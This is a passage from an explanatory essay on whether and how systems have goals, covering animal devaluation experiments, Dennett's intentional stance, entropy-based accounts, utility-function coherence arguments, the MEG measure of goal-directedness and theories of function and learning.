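If P is 0.5, an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) on goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) guarantees the same accuracy if it can handle goals of up to 101 steps.

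The proof uses either-or goals because the agent's choice between the two options shows which outcome is more likely. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70 per cent of the time. Someone gives it the goal of opening the door either more than k times or at most k times in ten pushes, and its first move has to commit it to one of these. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. It switches when k is about 7, which shows that each push has roughly a 70 per cent chance of working.

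Agents that are competent only at immediate goals need not have such a model. If pushing is the robot's best chance of opening the door now, it should push whether this works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we may be unable to infer any useful limits on these probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption that they are competent, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

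The result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it concerns a model of the world, which a robot told to keep the door shut could also use. The instruction each agent contains does represent a goal, but the theorem assumes this from the start. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning means using a goal and a model of the world to decide what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the agent's behaviour and a model, while their own method infers the model from the behaviour and the goal. What an animal knows about its surroundings can therefore help us identify its goal, but only if we also know what it does. A deer that walks to a dry stream may be looking for water if it does not know that the stream is dry, but it is probably after something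 else if it does.

### Goals that combine

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as mental representations with two main properties. They steer behaviour rationally, and they are *compositional*, meaning that they combine systematically with each other and with knowledge. A runner who wants to complete the Boston marathon and avoid injury will go on practice runs but lengthen them gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

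Abel and Ho argue that combining goals is different from combining the behaviours they produce. Suppose a rat knows two routes to a big cheese 10 metres ahead. Halfway along, one route passes through a small blue cheese 2 metres to the left, and the other through a small pink cheese 2 metres to the right. Averaging the two routes would take the rat straight down the middle, missing both small cheeses. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first, then work out a new route.

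A rat could also learn the new route by trial and error, without representing the goals. But this would take a lot of learning if the combinations kept changing, because ten cheeses make 1,023 possible sets to collect. Storing the goals separately from the routes therefore helps an animal that often faces new combinations. This doesn't show that every goal works this way, and Abel and Ho do not present their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal.

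They also point out that different representations can lead to much the same behaviour. Someone who wants to eat out less may act just like someone who wants to cook at home more. Cooking is probably the easier goal to plan for, because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. If so, the two people represent what they are doing differently, even if no one could tell from a record of their dinners.

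### Rats and devalued food

Abel and Ho cite experiments on *outcome devaluation* as a way to find out whether an action depends on a representation of its goal. A rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar may press because it wants the sugar and knows that pressing produces it. Or the sight of the lever may just trigger pressing, which psychologists call a habit. The two kinds of rat can look the same during training.

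To distinguish them, experimenters make the sugar less appealing and then give the rat another chance to press. *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes one way. After training, rats had free access to a sugar solution, away from the lever, for half an hour on each of three days. Each day, half of the rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the others with salt solution. The experimenters then brought back the lever for ten minutes at a time and counted the presses but delivered no sugar.

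Withholding the sugar is essential because a rat that still received it could press out of habit, taste the sugar and learn on the spot to stop. Without the sugar, the rat has never received anything unpleasant from pressing the lever. If it presses less than the others, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces sugar and that sugar makes it ill.

Rats sometimes pass this test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for different rewards, and the experimenters then let them eat their fill of one reward. When the levers no longer delivered rewards, the rats pressed the lever for the reward they had just had less than the other. The comparison matters because a rat that was merely less hungry or more tired would have pressed both levers less.

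Other rats fail this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate far fewer sugar pellets after lithium chloride had made them ill, but when pressing produced no pellets, they pressed as much as rats that had not been ill. They pressed less than the other rats only once pressing produced pellets again. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports rats whose pressing did not change after devaluation, although they visited the food tray less often. These rats evidently valued the food less, but their pressing did not depend on that value.

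*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* scores the difference between two levers as

(V − D) / (V + D)

where V is the number of presses for the reward that has kept its value and D the number for the devalued one. A rat that presses 60 times for one and 20 times for the other scores 0.5, and a rat that presses both equally scores 0. This makes it possible to describe behaviour as partly habitual.

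Before devaluation, both kinds of rat could have the goal of getting sugar under the behavioural definition. Afterwards, the rat with the habit keeps doing what used to produce sugar, so it might seem more persistent in pursuing that goal. The definition works better if the goal function measures food that the rat would currently eat and the perturbations include changes inside the rat, because the rat that adjusts then has this goal across a wider range of conditions than the rat with the habit. A behavioural test can therefore separate the two rats, but the natural explanation of the result is that only the rat that adjusts presses because of an inner state that represents the sugar.

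According to *Goal attributions in biology*, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson required an animal performing a goal-directed action to be sensitive both to devaluation and to whether its action causes the outcome. If the food starts to depend on a different action, for example, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha considers this causal requirement too strict, because an animal could act on states like beliefs and desires without being able to learn such connections. He adds that psychologists use "goal-directed" more narrowly than Mayr and Nagel did, and do not apply it to an insect's instinctive flight towards light.

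Okasha warns, however, that flexible behaviour can be misleading. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the route before setting out. Experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule about which way to move, based on the horizontal lines they can see. A spider could therefore get round a new obstacle without planning a route.

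### Looking for goals inside artificial agents

The inside of an artificial agent is easier to inspect and alter than the inside of a rat. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on an online forum, calls an agent "mechanistically" goal-directed if we can separate its workings into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. It compares this with the difference between two kinds of simple computing machine. A deterministic machine has only one possible next state for each input, while a nondeterministic machine may have several. Every nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same answers, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which kind we have. But the equivalent may need many more states, with a 20-state machine becoming one with over a million.

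In the same way, an agent with no stored goal might need a very large collection of rules to do what an agent with a stored goal does simply. The post conjectures that if goals are complicated enough and environments varied enough, agents that behave as if they had a goal will also represent it explicitly, but it offers no experiments to support this. Its example is a program that solves mazes, which might search systematically or rely on good rules of thumb. A reader replied that the two kinds of program would behave the same way only in the mazes used to train or test them. This suggests that more varied tests could reveal some of the difference without examining the program's internals.

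One way to look inside a neural network is to train a *probe* to read some feature from the network's internal activity, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. Researchers then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues caution that it may be unclear whether the information is in the network, in the probe or in both. A probe for goals also needs a list of possible goals to look for, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that behavioural methods assume such a list too.

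*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a conference paper from 2026, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about their goals. Suppose a delivery robot always goes to room 12, and an engineer finds the number 12 in its memory and changes it to 14. If the robot now goes to room 14 from anywhere in the building, and finds another way when a corridor is blocked, the number probably stored its goal. If the robot makes one different turn and doesn't reach room 14, the number was probably part of a stored route. If the number keeps changing back to 12, something in the robot is also stabilising the goal.

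### When a goal needs a representation

A bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient has some record of how concentrated the nutrient was a moment ago, but this is information about its surroundings, not its goal. Its tendency to seek *more* nutrient lies in how changes in concentration affect its turning. If we called this arrangement a representation of "more", almost anything that passed the behavioural test would have one, and requiring a representation would add very little. If a representation is instead a separate state, like the robot's room number, that can change while the rest of the system stays the same, a bacterium can have a goal without representing it.

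A representation is more useful for deciding *which* goal a system has. The woman searching her late father's house may know that she wants the letter and not the photograph in the same envelope, which settles a question her search left open. This supports Woodfield's objection that several goals can lead to the same final state.

Inner states are harder to use this way in a rat. A state that makes it press a lever for sugar solution might stand for sugar, for anything sweet or for something to drink. To find out, an experimenter could devalue the sugar and see whether the rat would still press for water or for an artificially sweetened drink. We would then be inferring what the state represents from the rat's behaviour in varied conditions, so the representation would not give us an independent way to identify the goal.

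Some ways of pursuing goals seem to require representations. If a rat presses a lever less after the sugar it delivers has been devalued, and does so before any new experience of the lever, the rat must have kept some information about what the lever produces. A person who combines two goals for the first time needs some way to keep both in mind while working out what to do. Impossible goals, such as Smith's goal of travelling faster than light, also seem to depend on what someone has in mind.

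## Is a goal a fact about the system or about how it is described?

Under the behavioural definition, the observer decides where the system ends, which environments count and which function of the states to test. Different choices might have given the same deer a different goal, or none. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that whether a system has a goal depends at least partly on how someone describes it.

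### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate the voltages in the computer, but can predict that the program will take an undefended queen.

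According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behaviour. Thermostats meet this test, which many people find hard to accept. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, recommend studying how far a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that a true agent needs.

How useful it is to describe a system as having a goal depends on who is predicting its behaviour. A visitor who knows only that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees can predict a good deal of what it will do, but an engineer who knows the wiring gains little from the idea. If having a goal meant being usefully described as having one, the thermostat would have a goal for the visitor but not for the engineer.

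Dennett answered that the intentional stance picks out a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order for shares. But they would miss that he could have placed the same order by countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. This pattern is very close to the one in the behavioural definition. On this reading, usefulness is a sign that the pattern is there, and the engineer and the visitor can agree about the thermostat.

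### Where the lost information goes

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, by the physicist Inés Samengo (2017), gives the observer a much larger part. Samengo starts from the fact that a system with a goal takes many possible initial states to a few final ones. A good football team, for example, gets the ball into the net wherever on the pitch it starts. She describes this as a fall in entropy, which here measures how uncertain an observer is about the system's state.

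Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is equally likely to start in any of eight rooms and always returns to its dock. The entropy of its position falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits at the start to log₂ 1 = 0 bits at the end, a loss of 3 bits. Nobody can tell from the docked robot's position where it began. Samengo also allows for occasional failures. If a rug in one room traps the robot whenever it starts there, the robot ends at the dock seven times in eight and on the rug once in eight. The final entropy is then about 0.54 bits, a loss of about 2.46 bits.

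The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world at the end would determine how it was at the start. The 3 bits must therefore still be somewhere, and if the robot keeps a log of its route, they are in the log. Someone who leaves the log out of the system will find a goal by Samengo's criterion, but someone who includes it will not, because the eight starting states then lead to eight different final states and no entropy is lost.

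Erasing the log only moves the information into the surroundings, and this takes energy. Samengo infers that any system that reaches its goal repeatedly needs something like a metabolism, even if it isn't alive. An animal takes in ordered glucose molecules and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can be arranged in many more ways.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through only from right to left, so all the gas gradually collects on the left. If we consider the gas alone, it behaves as though it wanted to shrink. But the demon has to remember where the molecules were, and if we include its memory in the system, the entropy stays constant and the apparent purpose disappears.

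Samengo concludes that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and that observers create them by choosing what to ignore. Brains do this because it saves effort, as when we expect a dog to bury its bone instead of keeping track of its neurons. An observer can still sensibly ascribe a goal to a system only if the goal predicts what the system does. If the demon that makes a gas contract stopped working every weekend, "the gas wants to shrink" would give wrong predictions on those days.

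Samengo's claim that goals and falls in entropy always go together seems wrong in both directions. A marble released from any of eight places in a bowl ends at the bottom, so its position loses 3 bits of entropy, as the robot's does. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to find a goal, but the baseline gives us a reason to exclude the marble. Conversely, if a room starts at 20 degrees and a thermostat keeps it there through a cold night, the thermostat has not lowered the entropy of the room's temperature, only stopped it from rising. A bacterium in a long channel may drift steadily towards more nutrient even as its position becomes more uncertain.

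Both observers can agree that the robot's position loses 3 bits and that its position and log together do not. Under the behavioural definition, the robot has the same goal with or without the log, because the goal function can depend on the robot's position alone.

### Several attributions for one behaviour

Even observers who agree on the boundary can disagree about the goal. Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. He may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off the rain, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract it.

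McGregor and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for such cases. An observer, called the theorist, starts with a system's *policy*, which gives the probabilities of its next action after any sequence of inputs and actions, including sequences that may never occur. The theorist then proposes a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that responds to each action with a new input and produces a signal whenever the system succeeds. The system need not be able to detect this signal.

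A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing success at least once. The theorist may then treat a system with that policy as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed there. The man's policy could be optimal both for a teleo-environment where umbrellas keep off the rain and success means arriving dry, and for one where umbrellas attract rain and success means arriving wet.

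Unlike this attribution, the behavioural definition takes the real environment into account. The man reliably arrives dry in that environment, so the definition favours the goal of staying dry. That would be wrong if he really had the strange belief about umbrellas.

The theorist must also explain how the attributed beliefs change as the system learns more. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but it also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded.

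This assumption can make the attributed beliefs look odd. Suppose the first step leads to situation X nine times in ten and situation Y otherwise, and the system can't tell which it is in. In X it has already succeeded, and action A would bring a second success. In Y it has not yet succeeded, and only action B would bring a first success. The best policy is to choose B, because a second success adds nothing. Someone who inferred beliefs from the behaviour might conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, although X was nine times as likely. The beliefs we attribute to a system therefore depend on the goal we attribute to it.

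The framework lets us attribute a goal to every system. Any policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain. If a policy is deterministic, there is also a teleo-environment for which it is the only optimal policy, because success becomes impossible if the system does anything other than what it actually does. For example, we could describe a clock as believing that it will fail for ever unless it ticks every second. McGregor and colleagues see this as a problem for identifying agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

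A policy that involves chance can never be the only optimal one if every policy is available, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of the "absent-minded driver" problem to show that limits on a system can change this. In a simple form, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is a half. Tossing a coin at each exit therefore gets him home a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

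The coin-tossing driver therefore has a goal that explains his behaviour, provided we also know that he has no memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help determine which attributions are better, but acknowledge that their framework does not yet do this. It can show that the belief attributed to the clock is consistent with its ticking, but not that the attribution is useless, which is the reason Dennett's test would exclude it.

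### A utility function for any behaviour

A similar problem affects *utility functions*, which assign a number to each possible outcome or history according to how much an agent values it. Coherence arguments aim to show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising some utility function. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each exchange. If they start with a cherry, a trader could swap it for a banana, then the banana for an apple, then the apple for a cherry, leaving them with the same fruit as before and three pence less.

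Some people took such arguments to imply that any sufficiently capable artificial agent would pursue goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system actually does after h, and 0 otherwise

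Every system maximises its own version of U perfectly, including a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories: an agent could always value the history that occurred above every other. The person with the fruit can be defended in the same way. AI Impacts compares such a case to an airline passenger who may pay for a series of flights that ends where it began, and who has not been cheated because they wanted the journey.

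The behavioural definition has the same gap, because a goal function can depend on a record of what has happened. For example, a function could be 1 if a deer has done exactly what one particular deer does in the same landscape, and 0 otherwise. It would be 1 for that particular deer in every landscape, but almost always 0 for a deer wandering at random. The function passes the test but gives no information about where the particular deer goes.

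One remedy is to restrict which goals the observer may consider. Suppose an animal makes ten choices between left and right, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. If any record can count as a goal, one will fit whatever the animal does. But if the observer names only four goals in advance (approaching food, avoiding food, approaching light and avoiding light), an animal choosing at random has at most a 4 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.4 per cent, of matching one of them perfectly, so a perfect match is good evidence of a goal.

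The restriction on which functions we allow needs a reason. We could allow only functions of what happens in the world, leaving out the system's own movements. We could also allow only functions that are simple to state, but simplicity depends partly on vocabulary, since "towards food" is a short description only for someone who has a word for food.

Another remedy is to require that a goal predict behaviour in new environments. An observer who has settled on "towards food" after ten choices can predict the next five, which an animal choosing at random would match with a probability of 1 in 32. A function that rewards just the ten choices already made gives no prediction for the next five. Shah's function covers new circumstances if h ranges over every possible history, but writing it down requires already knowing what the system would do in all of them.

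The behavioural definition must therefore also require the observer to state the goal function without using the system's behaviour in the test environments. The observer can still get the idea for a goal by watching the deer, as long as the test takes place in different environments.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's test. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

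To calculate this, we first have to know what the goal predicts. If we assumed that a system with a goal never made mistakes, a single lapse would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of success that the system could achieve. At each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option d with a probability proportional to

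exp(β × expected utility of d)

The number β measures how consistently the system pursues the goal. If β is 0, the system chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always chooses the best option, and if β is negative, it tends to choose badly. The score is then

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is the option the system chooses, p_β(D) is the probability the goal-based policy gives D, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the units are nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

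Suppose a mouse can tell whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.9 to moving towards the cheese, so the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
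| 100 per cent | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for the goal over pure chance. If the mouse moves towards the cheese in nine trials out of ten, that record would be about 40 times as probable under the goal-based policy as under coin tosses. A problem with more options can provide more evidence. With eight options, the highest possible score for one choice is ln 8, about 2.08 nats.

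A mouse that moved *away* from the cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.37, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance. Doubling every utility does not change the score, since halving β then gives the same predictions. The score is always zero if the system's choices can't affect the outcome.

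The 2024 experiments used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blew it an extra square upward. In one experiment, the agent acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. The more often it acted at random, the closer its score was to zero.

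In the other experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the target grew from one square to four. Its score for reaching the target fell as the task became easier, because success was then weaker evidence that it was trying to succeed. MacDermott and colleagues also searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, using a small neural network to represent the possible goals. The score from this search stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and reaching those squares was a narrower goal that predicted its movements better than the goal it had been given.

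A search of this kind raises Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the possible goals include all functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They avoid this by scoring goals that concern other variables, such as the agent's location. For the same reason, they think we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

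The choice of variables also matters when an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent then scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. For example, if a mouse can get cheese only by being in a certain square, it seems at least as goal-directed towards being in the square as towards getting the cheese. We therefore need not follow a system indefinitely to find evidence of a goal, but a high score does not distinguish an end from a means. To tell them apart, someone would have to move the cheese to another square and see where the mouse went.

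MEG also differs from Dennett's test because it compares the goal's predictions with chance, not with a physical explanation. Suppose we treat a stone on a ridge as choosing between two directions, and the steeper slope is sometimes on its left and sometimes on its right. The stone always rolls down the steeper slope, so it scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting down quickly, the same as a perfect mouse. The goal predicts the stone's path much better than chance does, but no better than gravity does. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Orseau and others in 2018, that estimates whether a system is more likely to be an "agent" with a goal or "just a device". That method is more likely to exclude the stone, though its result depends on which devices and goals the observer includes.

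### The mouse and the missing cheese

In 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argued that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of its objections concern cases where behaviour doesn't affect whether the goal is reached. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls in the mouse wherever it goes, every route reaches the black hole equally well.

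MacDermott and colleagues can answer that both mice score zero, since neither can affect the outcome. According to the critique, zero is then the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This objection seems to treat the score as a mark out of some maximum. If the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, zero means that we can't learn from this grid whether the mouse wants cheese. To find out, we would have to put the mouse in a grid with cheese, just as we had to release a mouse to find out what the cat at the empty hole was waiting for.

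The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, anything with protein, or cheese now but not later. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition. The critique argues that there is no general way to tell the original goal from the more specific one unless someone first defines both precisely, which is impractical outside toy examples.

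The critique also considers two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same time. If they are competing, what one should do depends on what the other will do. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can represent such situations, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit on measuring goals among animals or people who respond to each other. It is a weaker reason to think the goals are absent, and the critique itself acknowledges that failing to measure something does not show that it isn't there.

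The critique describes a later measure that deals with part of the problem. In 2025, Tom Everitt, who had helped develop MEG, and several others proposed measuring what a system can do before judging how hard it is trying. As an invented example, suppose a robot finds a cup 90 per cent of the time when that is its whole task, and lifts a cup in front of it 80 per cent of the time. If it used both abilities fully, it would fetch a cup about 72 per cent of the time. If it does so only 36 per cent of the time, lack of ability does not explain the difference. The method could therefore distinguish a system that lacks ability from one that does not fully use it. But it starts from a given task, so it does not establish whether the robot is after cups in general or only red ones.

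The critique concludes that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. It still accepts that such scores may have practical uses. It recommends putting systems in realistic simulations that include other agents and observing how their behaviour develops under different constraints.

### Boundaries, variables and possible goals

Whether we find a goal depends on where we draw the system's boundary, which variables we measure and which goals we consider. These choices have different implications for whether goals are real.

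The population density of a city depends on where we draw its boundary, but once we have drawn it, the density is a matter of fact. Figures for the centre and the whole city can differ without conflicting. The same is true of the gas and the demon. Samengo is right that someone has to choose what to include, but the observer does not decide what the gas then does. Most boundaries enclose nothing with an interesting goal. If we drew one round the left half of a deer and a nearby bush, we would find few outcomes that stayed the same across landscapes.

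A poor choice of variables can hide a goal, as it could in Powers's experiments with drifting bars. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score may be misleadingly low for this reason, and may change if we record an outcome in finer detail. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. These are limits of the measurements, and we can often overcome them by measuring something else or starting the system in more places, but any goal we then find was already there.

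The answer depends most on the set of possible goals. If any goal is allowed, then stones, clocks and twitching robots all have goals that they pursue perfectly, and we learn nothing about a deer by saying it has one. Goals would then be unreal in the relevant sense, because no behaviour could count against them. But if the observer has to state the goal first and test it in new environments, the attribution can turn out to be false. For example, a deer said to be seeking water might walk past a trough of water on a hilltop and lie down in the shade.

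This does not determine how specific a goal is, but experiments can settle more than the critique suggests. To find out whether the mouse is after any cheese or only cheddar, we can offer it brie. Another question in the critique is whether gaining the legal right to cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it. For a mouse it surely would not, since a change of owner makes no difference to where the mouse runs. But experiments can't settle whether a deer's goal is to gain water or for the rest of the world to lose that water. An observer who prefers one of these is only choosing a description, though both descriptions rule out the goal of lying in the shade.

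## What makes an outcome the system's own goal?

Young cuckoos in northern Europe fly to Africa alone in their first autumn. Suppose one hatches with its sense of direction reversed. Wherever it starts, it flies north, correcting for crosswinds and going round storms, until it starves in the cold. A heat-seeking missile with two crossed wires might steer away from hot engines just as reliably. Under the behavioural definition, the cuckoo has the directional goal of getting further north and the missile has the goal of getting away from heat, although most people would say that both have gone wrong.

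Under the definition, a failure is an outcome that differs from what the same system usually does, so the definition allows for occasional failures but can't show that the usual outcome is a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, raise this problem for theories that equate goals with attractors. Whatever state a system ends up in is an attractor, so on such a theory nothing could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The baseline excludes death as a goal, because an animal that acted at random would also die, and probably sooner, but it doesn't solve the problem in the cuckoo case.

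People would also judge the missile's error by its makers' standard and the cuckoo's by what seems to be a standard of its own. Philosophers have looked for the source of such standards in design, natural selection, learning and the way organisms keep themselves alive.

### Makers and their intentions

Engineers built the missile to hit aircraft, so it fails when it flies away from aircraft, even if it has never done anything else. Barandiaran and Rama accept that such a machine is goal-directed, but they do not accept that it is purposeful in the full sense, because its designer or user supplied the end. Mayr held a similar view. According to Nahas, he thought that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target.

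Design can only pass on a standard that someone already has. Nahas describes an argument by the philosopher Hans Jonas about a pilot who merely follows orders. The pilot's purposes come from a commander, whose own purposes also need a source. The chain has to end with someone whose purposes don't come from anyone else, so design can't be the source of every goal.

Something that was made can still have goals of its own, and its maker's intention does not decide what they are. Suppose chemists assembled a living bacterium, molecule by molecule, to clean up oil spills, but it fed on sugar and swam away from the oil to find some. It would fail as a cleaning product, but it would be strange to say that the bacterium was making a mistake by swimming towards its food.

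### Ancestors

Natural selection could provide a standard that nobody intended. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) summarises Larry Wright's 1973 version of the historical view of functions. Roughly, something has the function of producing an effect if it exists or persists because of that effect. Butlin mentions Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak meets Wright's condition, but poisoning people is not its function.

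Ruth Millikan and others tied functions more closely to natural selection. On this kind of account, the cuckoo's sense of direction malfunctions when it takes the bird north, even though it has always done so, because the bird inherited it from cuckoos whose sense of direction took them south, where they survived the winter.

This standard depends on the bird's ancestry, not on anything inside the bird now. Nahas uses a similar point against Mayr, who thought a program in the organism contains its goal. If a mutation reversed the cuckoo's sense of direction, its genetic program would direct it north, and nothing in the program would mark this as an error. To call it an error, Mayr would have to appeal to the selection that shaped earlier programs, but he wanted to explain goals by a program at work in the present.

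Suppose lightning strikes a marsh and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a healthy young cuckoo. (Philosophers usually tell this story about a man.) The duplicate flies south, corrects for the wind and hunts for caterpillars. It has no ancestors, so on the selection account none of its parts has a function and none can malfunction. This may be acceptable if "malfunction" just compares a part with its predecessors, but it is much harder to believe that the duplicate is not trying to fly south. If a hawk attacked the duplicate and the original, we would predict and explain their escapes in the same way.

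### Learning from results

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that an agent's behaviour must come from its own learning. In Butlin's example, a bird pecks at various things and discovers that red pellets are good to eat. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state indicates pellets.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to each category, and an algorithm then adjusted its connections according to the correct label. If an internal pattern came to indicate pandas, it would produce the label "panda" because it indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

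Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet did not learn to do one thing for the sake of a later result. Its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. Such learning, from correct answers, is called supervised learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives numerical rewards instead, and its actions affect the situations it will face. A method called Q-learning stores an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the latest estimate some of the way towards a better one. The error in the estimate is

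R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a robot can either press a button, which earns 1 point and ends the trial, or enter a corridor, which earns nothing. Opening a door at the end of the corridor earns 10 points and ends the trial. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects the whole error each time. After it first opens the door, its estimate for doing so is 10. The next time it enters the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for entering rises to 9. This is more than the 1 point for the button, so the robot now prefers the corridor because it can open the door there.

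Butlin holds that systems that learn in this way have goals, and that an action can fail by contributing too little to the total reward. Engineers usually choose the rewards, so a critic could ask why the goal is any more the robot's own than a target they had set directly. Butlin mentions the idea that an agent should have some independence from its designers' knowledge. The robot does work out for itself how to earn rewards, but it has no such independence in what it is rewarded for.

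The emphasis on history also separates systems that behave identically. Engineers could record what the robot does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy it. Butlin says that the copy would not be an agent, but that the original would remain one even after engineers switched off its learning. He distinguishes the robots by why they act as they do. No test of behaviour could then tell them apart, so the behavioural definition would give both the same goal.

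In 2022, Butlin applied the same test to language models trained only to predict the next word. He concluded that they were not agents, because during training their outputs did not affect their later inputs. A model further trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could pass the test.

Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not play the role that Dretske gave to learning. Butlin replies that thermostats and plants would then count as agents. He accepts that this does not fully justify requiring learning, and otherwise he grants Dretske's view. The reply will not persuade anyone who already thinks that thermostats have goals. It would also be odd if a bird that had learned to peck at red pellets had a goal, but a young cuckoo migrating to Africa by instinct had none. Butlin limits his claim to the kind of goal that agents have, and notes that people use "goal"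 in several ways.

### Closure and self-maintenance

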